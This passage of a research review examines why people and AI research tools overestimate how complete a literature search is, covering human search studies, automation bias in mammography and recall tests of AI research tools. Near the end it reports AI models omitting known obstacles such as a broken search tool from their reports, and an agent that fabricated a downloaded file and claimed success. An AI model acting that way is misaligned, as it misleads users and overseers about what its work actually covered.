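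People spent most of that extra time going back to documents they had saved, adding or removing some, and writing their answers. All of this counted as part of the session, so not all of the 60% was unnecessary searching. In 78% of the tasks, people opened no new document after they had seen a complete set. They often followed a suggested query or a link immediately after reaching a complete set, but queries they wrote themselves made up less than a tenth of their actions at any point from then on.

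The people who did open new documents had not necessarily underestimated their recall, either. A complete set was enough for one answer, but a task could have up to five such sets, so there were often more relevant documents to find. These people also had no list of the documents they needed, and even a perfectly calibrated searcher who already has enough may need to look at a few more results to discover that they add nothing.

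Judging from the logs, searchers seem to find it about as hard to recognise when they have enough as when they don't. Blackshaw and Fischhoff's result could explain both problems. If people's estimates respond only weakly to how a search is going, they will tend to be too confident in a poor search and not confident enough in a good one. But this is a guess, because Zhuang and colleagues did not analyse what people thought they still had to find. The tasks in their study also needed only a few documents, far fewer than Blair and Maron's lawyers wanted.

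### Are professionals better judges?

Librarians and other trained searchers might know better than most people how much a search can miss, but the available studies mostly report what these searchers found without recording what they thought they had found.

Saracevic and Kantor paid 36 outside searchers, whose searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents that the nine searches for a question found together. Individual searches ranged from none to 81%. True recall was probably lower. The average matches the one from STAIRS, but it may not reflect the same failure, because most of the questions came from people who wanted precise searches. We can't tell whether the searchers were overconfident without knowing how much they thought they had found.

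The searchers would have had little to base an estimate of recall on. Saracevic and Kantor found no useful predictor of recall among features such as the number of terms, commands or rounds of searching, or how often the searcher used DIALOG. The only useful predictor was a score on a test of learning style, and it explained less than 5% of the variation. Precision was also a poor guide to recall, with a correlation of only about 0.16.

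Searchers would naturally expect high recall if they had tried every term they could think of, spent a long time searching, or found that nearly all their results were relevant. In this study, the closest available measures of these signs barely predicted recall. The analysis compared searches for different questions, so a longer search might still find more than a shorter one for the same question. But a searcher couldn't use effort alone to tell which of several completed searches had low recall. Experience may not correct this either, because a professional who never learns what their searches missed can run thousands without finding out which of their guesses about recall were wrong.

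Later evaluations of legal searching came closer to recording searchers' beliefs about their results along with the results themselves. TREC's Legal Track recreated the discovery stage of a lawsuit. In 2016, the organisers of TREC's Total Recall Track required participants to "call their shot" by declaring when they believed they had found as many of the relevant documents as reasonably possible with proportionate effort. The organisers could then measure the results at that point.

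Like the STAIRS lawyers' signatures, that declaration reflects both a belief about what remains unfound and a decision about whether to keep searching. Asking searchers to estimate numerically how much they had missed when they stopped would separate the belief from the decision, and sampling the documents left behind would show how accurate the belief was. Few studies seem to have done both with librarians, systematic reviewers or patent searchers, so there is little evidence on whether training corrects overconfidence about recall.

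The table lists what each group of researchers recorded and what they could compare it with. Only some of the comparisons involve recall, and these use different measures of it.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Blair and Maron | Lawyers' signed satisfaction, after asking for at least 75% recall | Recall estimated from samples of documents the searches had missed |
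| Fischhoff and MacGregor | Expectations of finding information quickly | Performance in a statistical reference book |
| Blackshaw and Fischhoff | Confidence of succeeding | Success on each task |
| *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome* | Predicted difficulty, effort and outcome | The same people's answers after the task |
| White and Horvitz | Beliefs about medical treatments, and confidence in them | Conclusions of Cochrane reviews |
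| Lancaster and colleagues | Satisfaction | Share of the important items found |
| Hildreth | Satisfaction | Relevance of the books students wrote down, ignoring any they missed |
| Saracevic and Kantor | Satisfaction with the combined results of nine searches | Each search's share of the relevant documents in those results |
| Su (1994) | Satisfaction with completeness | Users' own judgments of success |
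| Zhuang and colleagues | What people did during a session | The point at which they had seen enough documents to answer |

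## Why do missing results go unnoticed?

People who search a large collection nearly always find something useful, which may partly explain why they overestimate how much they have found. Don Swanson argued in 1960 that finding so much on any subject "creates an illusion that little remains hidden", and called this the "fallacy of abundance". The search seems successful because it finds a satisfying amount of material, but the searcher can't assess what it missed. Blair, who quotes the passage, adds that it is hard to write a reasonable query that returns nothing relevant from a large collection. Finding a few good documents is therefore weak evidence of a good search, because a poor search would probably have found some too.

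A searcher who finds 40 good papers among the first 50 results can't tell whether recall is 80%, because only 50 good papers exist, or 10%, because 400 do. The 40 papers may even be evidence of low recall, because a search engine can produce such a list more easily when there are more good papers to find. If it did so 30% of the time when there were 50 good papers and 90% of the time when there were 400, a searcher who started out thinking the two totals equally likely should now think 400 three times as likely as 50. Their best estimate of recall would be 27.5%, based on a one-in-four chance of 80% and a three-in-four chance of 10%.

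This reasoning holds only if the person stopped at a fixed point in a longer list. If several broad queries had returned only 50 documents in total, that would be some evidence that few exist.

Blair also describes a misunderstanding that makes evaluators give up too early and probably affects searchers too. Looking up an address is simple matching, so a failed lookup usually means the address isn't there. Searching for documents about an idea is much less exact, because authors express the same idea in different words. Someone who expects it to work like an address lookup will take a few empty queries as a sign that little is left to find, when the queries may just have used the wrong words.

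Swanson's fallacy of abundance was an observation about document searches, not an experimental result, and Blair applied it to the STAIRS lawyers after the fact. But it can be tested. If it is right, people should think a search is more complete when they find 40 of 400 relevant papers than when they find 4 of 40, although recall is 10% both times. If they do, even a rough estimate of how many relevant papers exist should help them judge completeness, because they could compare it with the number they found.

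### Overlooking what isn't shown

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Baruch Fischhoff, who later studied how well people judge their own searches, used one in a 1978 experiment with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). One group saw six main causes, and two other groups saw only three of the six. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the main causes probably didn't cover everything.

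| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | – | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | – | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | – | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
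| What "all other problems" should have been | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The table leaves out the shares that the group of 29 gave to the three causes they saw: 43.2% for the battery, 30.9% for the fuel system and 11.6% for the engine. The bottom row shows what "all other problems" would have been if students with the shortened trees had moved the removed causes' shares there. Instead, they spread most of the difference across the causes they could still see. Slovic and colleagues concluded that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind". In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

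The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics with a shortened tree put "all other problems" at 21.5%, about half of the 44.1% it should have been. Students with the same tree gave it less than a third of what it should have had, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), though, so the difference is only suggestive.

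*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers a different explanation for results like these. People may start by giving every category on a list an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Someone who knows nothing about cars, for example, would divide the 100 failures evenly among the branches of either tree. On the full tree, the three removed causes and "all other problems" are four of the seven branches, so they get 57%. On the shortened tree, "all other problems" is one of four branches, so it gets 25%. The share falls by 32 points even though the person hasn't forgotten anything.

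The students' shares fell short by 33 and 38 points, and the mechanics' by 23. The form of the question could account for much of the effect, though an even split can't explain all of it, since students with the full tree gave the battery five times the share they gave mischief. The mechanics' smaller error also fits the paper's finding that the bias weakens as people know more about the subject.

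All of this evidence comes from asking people to divide a total among listed categories, which searchers rarely do. It may apply best to a report with headings, if readers take the headings to be the main divisions of the subject. Both explanations predict that naming the missing categories would help. For a search, these might be the databases, languages or kinds of study that it left out.

### Deciding with half the facts

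The psychologists David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes have studied a similar tendency in consumers, called omission neglect. People who judge a product from a short description tend to form firm opinions without allowing for the features it leaves out. They do better when something draws their attention to the gap, such as a fuller description of a competing product. Judging products is also a different task from searching for documents, but this work suggests that, before looking at any results, searchers should write down what kinds of evidence they need.

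Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested how people feel about a decision when half the arguments are missing. They asked 1,261 Americans to read an article about a school that was running out of water and might have to merge with another. Some read the full version, which had three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Other participants read the neutral fact and the three arguments for one side only.

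People with the shorter versions read only the case for merging or only the case against. They rated their information just as adequate as people with the full article did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. Their recommendations depended heavily on which arguments they saw. Among people with the full article, 55% recommended merging, compared with 88% of those who saw only the case for it and 23% of those who saw only the case against.

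The equal ratings of adequacy are less surprising than they sound, because the questionnaire asked whether the information was relevant, important, believable and trustworthy, as well as sufficient in quantity. Three arguments can have those other qualities even when another three are missing. The extra confidence of people with the shorter versions may have come from seeing only arguments that supported the same conclusion, rather than from having less information. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

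Participants didn't think they knew everything, either. When asked how curious they were to read a second article, their average rating was 70 out of 100. Biologists likewise told interviewers that they worried about what their searches had missed.

Outside the laboratory, people who feel well informed do seem somewhat more likely to be well informed. *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment* describes a survey of European cancer patients, in which those who felt informed about their options were modestly more likely to say that their oncologist had discussed combining treatments. Still, of the 985 who answered both questions, 254 (about a quarter) felt that they knew enough but said that their oncologist had never discussed it. Some of them may not have been candidates for such treatment, in which case the doctor left out nothing important.

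Half of the people with one-sided articles then read the missing arguments. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and about a third of them changed their recommendation. Nobody can show searchers the documents their search missed, but searchers can look for evidence against their conclusion. If the experiment carries over to document search, this should help more than collecting more papers that agree with them.

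### Stopping when the results repeat

A searcher who can't see what is missing still has to decide when to stop. Maxwell (2020), in *Searching, Stopping and User Modelling*, describes two simple stopping rules that researchers devised after watching wild chickadees look for food. Under the first, a person stops after finding a set number of items, and under the second, they stop when a certain time has passed since the last find.

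Stopping after a set number of results gives no information about recall. A long run without a relevant result is more informative, but only if the remaining relevant documents would have been easy to find. Suppose that one in 30 of the 3,000 unread results is relevant. Someone who stops after 20 irrelevant results in a row has about a 50% chance of stopping after the next 20, with 100 relevant documents still unread.

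Reading further down a list may also make a search feel more thorough than it is. Maxwell gives figures from 53 people who used a search system. The 15 "naïve" searchers went through about twelve results per query on average. The 15 "savvy" ones went through between four and five, but collected about twice as much relevant material.

Searchers may also stop because they keep seeing the same papers. They would see repeats if they had found nearly everything, but also if all their queries drew on the same part of the literature.

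Suppose 400 papers are about working from home, but only 50 use the phrase "remote work". The others use words such as "telework" or "telecommuting". A searcher who includes "remote work" in every query finds 40 of the 50 papers with the first query. If the second query also finds 40, at least 30 of them must be repeats. After a few more queries, nearly every result is a repeat, but the searcher has found at most 50 of the 400 papers, a recall of 12.5%. The STAIRS evaluators had to overcome the same obstacle when they followed one engineering problem through five different names.

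Rewording a query doesn't help if the missing documents aren't in the index. Two search services that draw on the same database will both miss whatever it lacks, and users could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation that nothing is missing. Following references has a similar weakness, because authors in one field tend to cite one another and may all overlook the same work in another field. Getting the same results again is good evidence of high recall only when the later search had a fair chance of finding different documents.

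Stopping rules come from research on searching, unlike the fault tree or the school article, but someone's decision to stop is still poor evidence of how much they think they have found. If repetition does mislead searchers, changing both the search terms and the database should help them judge recall better, and they should treat repeated results as a reason to stop only after making both changes.

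### Taking no mark as a sign that nothing is there

Some people who check mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer use software that marks suspicious areas. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when the software fails to mark a cancer. The study used an early system, the R2 ImageChecker M100. It had marked about 90% of cancers in a previous evaluation, but it also put an average of two marks on each case, so many marks were false alarms.

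Twenty readers from British screening centres looked at 60 cases with the software's marks. Half of the patients had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. The readers did so badly that the researchers showed the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers to find out whether the cases were simply hard. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers called a patient with cancer back for further tests.

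| What the software did | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Excluding those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it.

Alberdi and colleagues could not randomly assign readers to the two groups because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the software did somewhat worse even on the cancers it had marked, and they called back fewer healthy patients. They may have been more reluctant to call anyone back, but this would not easily explain why the gap between the groups was 25 points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for marked ones. The readers with the software were not less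 qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 who worked without it.

These readers had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. All of them had used the software in an earlier trial, in which only one or two of the 7 to 13 unmarked cases in each set of 60 had cancer. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer. Nobody told the readers that the software would miss more cancers this time, and some got the opposite impression. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five said the marks were more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

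The researchers suggest that readers may have examined unmarked images less carefully. They may also have dismissed something suspicious because the software had not marked it. Readers were told to look at the films as usual before checking the software's output, but this precaution does not seem to have been enough.

Newer software has not removed the problem. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 cases in which a modern AI system had missed a cancer. Readers detected 71% of those cancers without the AI and 39% with it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) describes a paired study of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. It compares each reader's performance under both conditions, which avoids the main weakness of the 2004 comparison.

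The 2026 study also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But a drop of about 6% seems small beside a 32-point fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

Software like this can still help radiologists overall, even if it makes the cancers it misses much harder to catch. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, while spending less time looking at the parts of the breast that were not suspicious. If a hypothetical system marked 90% of cancers and raised detection of those from 85% to 95%, but lowered detection of the rest from 71% to 39%,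 overall detection would rise from about 84% to 89%.

None of these experiments involved documents, so applying their results to search tools is an extrapolation, and one that may understate the problem in one respect. A radiologist has the whole image and could find an unmarked cancer by looking harder, but a reader can't find an omitted paper by rereading the report. The reader has to search elsewhere, and will probably do so only if they doubt the report.

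If people take a tool's failure to mention something as evidence that it doesn't exist, it should help to tell them how often the tool misses things and which topics it searched without success rather than never searched. The wording may also matter, since *The message matters* cites earlier research showing that how detection software presents its results affects how many cancers people find.

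## What do current AI research tools miss, and do they say so?

In recent tests, AI research tools usually missed more than half of the documents in a reference set, which is an independently compiled list of relevant documents used to score a search. Sometimes they missed more than nine-tenths. Some of the missing documents never came up in a search, some were on websites that kept the tools out, and others dropped out after the tools had found them. The most detailed evidence comes from Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*

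### The 102-article test

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. For a review published in 2025, David Schultz and two colleagues searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume". They found 102 peer-reviewed articles published between 1968 and 2023. Four were specifically about the plume, and another 14 made it integral to their argument. The other 84 mentioned it only in passing.

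Al Kalbani and colleagues tested five tools against this reference set of articles in July and August 2026. Three were online assistants in their deep-research modes. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's own computer and can use its browser. The researchers gave all five the same prompt, which named the databases Schultz had used, asked for as many articles as possible and required evidence that the phrase appeared in each. They ran the two coding agents again after logging in to the University of Manchester's library.

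| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 (41%) | 82 (80%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 (39%) | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 (16%) | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 (15%) | 79 (77%) |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 (7%) | not tested |
| All five together | – | 57 (56%) | – |

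Every article that the tools named was in the reference set, so their precision was 100%. Someone who read the seven articles from Claude's web interface would have found nothing wrong with them and no sign that another 95 existed. The worst STAIRS search, with 2.8% recall, would have looked just as good.

The tools did somewhat better on the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantively, but each found only 4 to 12 of them. Together, they found three of the four articles specifically about the plume. All of them missed the fourth, a 1998 study in the journal *Weather*. That journal published nearly half of the 45 articles that no tool found. The table covers the journals with at least three articles in the set.

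| Journal | Publisher | Articles in the set | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weather and Forecasting* | American Meteorological Society | 5 | 5 |
| *International Journal of Climatology* | Wiley | 6 | 6 |
| *Natural Hazards and Earth System Sciences* | Copernicus | 3 | 3 |
| *Monthly Weather Review* | American Meteorological Society | 4 | 3 |
| *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society* | Wiley | 13 | 9 |
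| *Meteorological Applications* | Wiley | 3 | 2 |
| *Atmospheric Research* | Elsevier | 7 | 4 |
| *Weather* | Wiley | 35 | 13 |
| *Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres* | Wiley | 3 | 0 |

The tools also found recent articles more often. They found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onward (78%), but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%) and 2 of the 4 older ones. Part of the reason is that Wiley offers the text of *Weather* articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a program can't search them for a phrase. Of the articles from that period, the tools found 2 of the 11 in *Weather* and 7 of the 11 in other journals.

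Logging in to the library changed the pattern differently for the two agents:

| Share of articles found | Published before 2000 | Published from 2020 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, without login | 28% | 59% |
| Codex, with login | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Code, without login | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Code, with login | 39% | 93% |

Most of the articles gained with the login came from Wiley's journals, where both agents ended up with 53 of 62. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that access limited the tools more than capability did. The size of the gains supports this, but besides giving the agents the library's subscriptions, the login also got them past websites that had blocked them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, but its site blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the 11 in the set without the login. Codex,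 which the site did not block, found 8. Even with the login, the agents missed 20 and 23 articles.

The results would probably look different for a more ordinary topic. Because the search was for an exact phrase, the tools didn't need synonyms, which the STAIRS searchers had struggled to think of. But most of the articles mention the plume only in the body, so a tool had to search full texts to find them. A search for trials of a treatment would depend more on wording and less on access to full texts, since many of the trials would be recognisable from their titles and abstracts. Also, 82% of the articles mention the plume only in passing, and missing those would harm few people writing about it. The figures for the 18 substantial articles are a better guide to what a user would lose.

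The researchers ran each tool only once, on entry-level paid plans that limit how much each run can search. They did not control whether the tools were logged in to anything during the main comparison, so a difference like 42 against 40 means very little. The models are also no longer the latest, as OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How a relevant document gets lost

A tool can lose a document before it searches, by wording the query badly. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote search strategies for 81 published systematic reviews. The studies to be found all had PubMed identifiers, so gaps in the database can't explain the losses. Average recall was 62%, but 35 strategies found every study and 18 found none. In a second set of results, 62 strategies found every study and only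 3 found none.

Even the form of a query can affect what a tool finds. Elicit is an AI tool for finding and summarising academic papers. According to *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, one Elicit search on glaucoma and hearing loss returned 270 results, including 15 of the 30 studies in a published review. When the researchers searched for the same subject using AND and OR, as librarians do in medical databases, Elicit returned none of the 30.

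Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, followed documents through several stages. In February and March 2025, they put the questions from four evidence reviews to Elicit and looked for the 195 publications that the reviews had included. Elicit searched Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers, and picked the 500 that seemed most relevant to each question. It then scored those 500 against inclusion criteria, which Lau and Golder had edited to match the original reviews. Adding up their results for the four reviews gives this breakdown:

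| What happened to the publication | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar did not list it | 15 | 8% |
| Semantic Scholar listed it, but Elicit did not pick it for the 500 | 76 | 39% |
| Elicit picked it for the 500, then screened it out | 34 | 17% |
| Elicit included it | 70 | 36% |

More publications were lost in choosing the 500 than at any other step, and Lau and Golder found this step less transparent and less reproducible than an ordinary database search. Paywalls can't explain most of the loss, because 51 of the 76 publications were free to read. Access seemed to matter most in the Spanish plume test, but it probably mattered less here because Elicit was choosing papers by their titles and abstracts and didn't need to find a phrase in the body of the text.

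Losses at successive stages compound. Elicit included 104 of the 195 publications (53%) in the 500 it screened and kept 70 of those (67%), so it found 36% overall. It would still have found only 53% with perfect screening, and 67% with a perfect choice of 500 and the same screening.

A document can also be in an index but impossible to find there. Web of Science covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for "Spanish plume". Google Scholar, which covers full texts, returned 183. But Google Scholar restricts automated use. It interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and stopped Claude Code after 15 results. Neither agent could use Web of Science without the university's subscription. A person could have searched Google Scholar for the phrase and read through the results.

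When a tool does find a paper, it may be able to read only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six journals, the claim was weaker in the discussion section than in the abstract. A tool that reads only abstracts could cite the right paper but omit the doubts expressed in its discussion section.

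Abstracts also leave out details that a tool needs to judge relevance. Elicit screened out several studies because of "uncertainties around explicit UK context", which suggests their abstracts didn't make clear where the work was done. It rejected another study that met every criterion because the study scored 4.8 and the cut-off, which Elicit sets automatically, required a score above 4.8.

Where relevance is more a matter of opinion, a model's choices can differ greatly from a person's. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) compared the papers that a model and human researchers selected from the same 280 on changes in food systems, and found that the selections overlapped by only 20%. People also disagree about relevance, so the model didn't necessarily miss 80% of what mattered. But the model wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review when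 it used its own selection, and a critical one with attention to power when it used the researchers'. Nobody had asked for either slant, and a reader who saw only one review would not have known that the other was possible.

Tools can also judge too many articles relevant. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave the full text of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, so some of the 18 would have been hard to pick out.

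Important articles did go missing when the same tools wrote up the literature. Given all 102 articles, Claude Code cited 79, NotebookLM 41 and Codex 27. A good synthesis doesn't need to cite articles that mention the topic only in passing, but NotebookLM left out 2 of the 18 substantial articles, and Codex left out 5, including 4 published in 2020 or later. Better searching would not have helped, because the tools already had the articles.

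In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) also report that Google's Deep Research, searching on its own, looked at a large number of relevant sources on African languages but often left many of them out of its reports. The test covered only three reports from each of two early-2025 tools, and the researchers rated the reports themselves.

### Results from other tests

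Recall figures from different tests are hard to compare, mainly because the tests count different documents as relevant. A systematic review sets its inclusion criteria in advance, so another team applying them should end up with much the same studies. *TaxoBench* (2026) instead scores tools on whether they find the papers that experts cited on a topic. Two experts would not cite exactly the same papers, so even an excellent search would fall well short of 100% recall.

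*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) has a narrower target, the original articles behind a table of measurements of how calcium binds to a heart protein. The table was published in 2006, and the prompt asked for up to 20 articles published before 2005. The percentages fit a reference set of 19 articles. If that is right, a tool could list all 19 only if it listed no more than one other article.

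| Test | What counted as relevant | Tools | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | Articles containing an exact phrase | Five tools, summer 2026 | 7–41%; two agents reached 77% and 80% with a library login |
| Lau and Golder | Studies meeting the criteria of four evidence reviews | Elicit, early 2025 | 26–69% |
| *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* | Studies included in four glaucoma reviews | Elicit | 6–50% |
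| *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* | Original articles behind an expert's table | Seven deep-research agents | About half for the best agent |
| *TaxoBench* | Papers that experts cited on a topic | Seven deep-research agents, then three newer ones | At most 21%, then at most 25% |

Lau and Golder also scored the original reviews' searches, which averaged 94.5% recall against Elicit's 39.5%. The comparison slightly favors the original searches, because the only misses counted against them were 11 eligible studies that Elicit found. Studies that both missed did not affect either score, but including a few of them would not close the 55-point gap.

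The calcium test shows how much luck can affect a single search. Its researchers ran each agent five times with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average recall, but its runs found from 37% to 74% of the articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 5% to 37%. GPT-5.5 averaged 38.9% and was much more consistent. The 37-point gap between Opus 4.8's best and worst runs is larger than the 34-point gap between the best and worst tools in the main Spanish plume comparison, so running each tool once is not enough to rank them. The 62-point gain that Claude Code made with a library login is much harder to attribute to luck.

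The newer agents in *TaxoBench* found more of the experts' papers mainly because they listed more papers overall, and their precision fell. A longer list than last year's tool gave may be more complete, but its length alone is a poor sign of how much is still missing.

None of these tests included a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Later models may well be better at writing queries and judging relevance. They may gain less where the obstacle is a subscription, a scanned page or a website that blocks automated requests, because a more capable model doesn't remove these obstacles.

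### Do the tools report what they missed?

Most tools don't keep a record that would let a user check what was left out. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that deep-research tools do not record which studies they exclude. Elicit does better at the screening stage, where its spreadsheet shows which criteria each of the 500 papers met. A user could have read through the spreadsheet and found the 34 publications that Elicit wrongly screened out, but not the other 91 it missed, which had never reached the spreadsheet.

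Gemini's report in the Spanish plume test was harder to check. Gemini reported screening 277 records and accepting 35 articles, but named only 16 of them. A careful reader could have noticed that 19 were missing, but not which ones. If all 19 were genuine, Gemini found 34% of the set but showed the user only 16%. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise users to check a tool's search record for websites that blocked it, and warn that a tool "will not point out its own weak spots".

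A tool might not report a gap for two reasons. It may leave out an error it received, such as a website refusing its request. Or none of its queries may have returned a paper, in which case it has no evidence that the paper exists and can report only where it searched and which queries it ran. Training a model to be more honest could fix the first problem but not the second.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the first kind of reporting, called "Broken Search Tool." The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't say so. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research in the Spanish plume test, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent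 this kind of deception, so users of those products would probably see fewer failures from either model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous generation did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, although they performed about the same on most other alignment tests.

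A model might be better at reporting a missing file than a paywalled journal, or the reverse, but the situations are similar. In both, the model can't get something it needs, finishes the job with what it has, and may or may not mention the problem. Added instructions helped, which also suggests that the models can detect these obstacles but often don't report them.

Some agents have gone further and covered up the failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes 200 tasks in which researchers obstructed the agent, for example with a broken or missing tool. In one example, an agent asked to download a file made up the contents, saved them under the expected name and told the user that it had succeeded. If an agent did this with a research paper, the report would cite the paper even though nobody had read it, and the user would have no reason to look for it again.

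### "I found none" and "none exists"

A model can sometimes work out what a set of documents lacks. In another part of the Spanish plume study, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM had the full text of all 102 articles and had to identify gaps in the research. NotebookLM listed four gaps and attributed all of them to the articles' authors. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles did not contain. Both pointed out, for example, that nobody had traced the origin of the air across many plume events. Several of their suggestions were close to the recommendations in Schultz's review, which the researchers had withheld from them.

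But these tools had the whole reference set. A tool that has found only 7 of 102 articles could use the same reasoning to report a research gap that one of the other 95 had already filled. Such a mistake might be more convincing when it comes from a model that is better at spotting what its documents lack.

The same study's prompt instructed the tools to write "Not established by the provided sources" when they had no evidence for a point. This wording is safe because it covers only the documents the tool was given. But when describing where the literature agreed, all three tools expressed more confidence than the articles justified. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus", even though the prompt had forbidden the tools to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. Saying that everyone agrees implies that no dissenting article exists, which is hard to know even with all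 the articles at hand and much harder after an incomplete search.

How far an empty search supports the claim that nothing exists depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that, before searching, a relevant article is as likely to exist as not. If one does exist, the search has a chance *r* of finding it. After an empty search, the chance that an article exists is:

(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)

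If *r* is 80%, roughly Codex's recall with a library login, an empty search lowers the chance that a relevant study exists from 50% to about 17%. If *r* is 41%, its recall without the login, the chance falls only to about 37%. If the search tool was broken, *r* is zero and the chance stays at 50%. These figures are only illustrative, because they apply recall on one topic to another. A tool could write "no studies have examined this question" in all three cases, and the user could not tell which one applied without knowing where the tool had searched, what search terms it had used and which sites had blocked it.

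## What do users of AI research tools believe about omissions?

No published study seems to have asked users of an AI research tool how much of the relevant literature it had found and compared their answers with a reference set. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study. They covered perceived completeness or recall, noticed omissions, and interviews with researchers, but could easily have missed a study in a medical or library journal.

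Some studies measure what AI research tools find but not what users think they find. For example, *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) put medical questions to three chatbots and checked 720 responses against the studies included in Cochrane reviews. Recall averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Someone who guessed 39% every time would have been right on average but often wrong by 30 points or more.

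In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a literature review system they built. AI agents draft each stage of the review, and a person has to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. Sixty-three people, most of them researchers or students, tried it for about 15 minutes and rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Nineteen gave a low rating, 22 chose the middle of the scale and 22 gave a high rating.

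Islam and colleagues did not measure the system's recall, so the 22 trusting users may have been overconfident or right. Some may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the approvals that CoSLR already required. A user can also trust a summary of certain papers while thinking that many other papers exist.

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and Li, 2026) studies judgments of completeness, but by AI agents rather than people. Each task uses a document that covers a topic thoroughly, such as a Wikipedia article, and the agent sends queries to retrieve passages from it. The test measures how much of the document the agent found and how well it judged what might still be missing. The same design should work with people.

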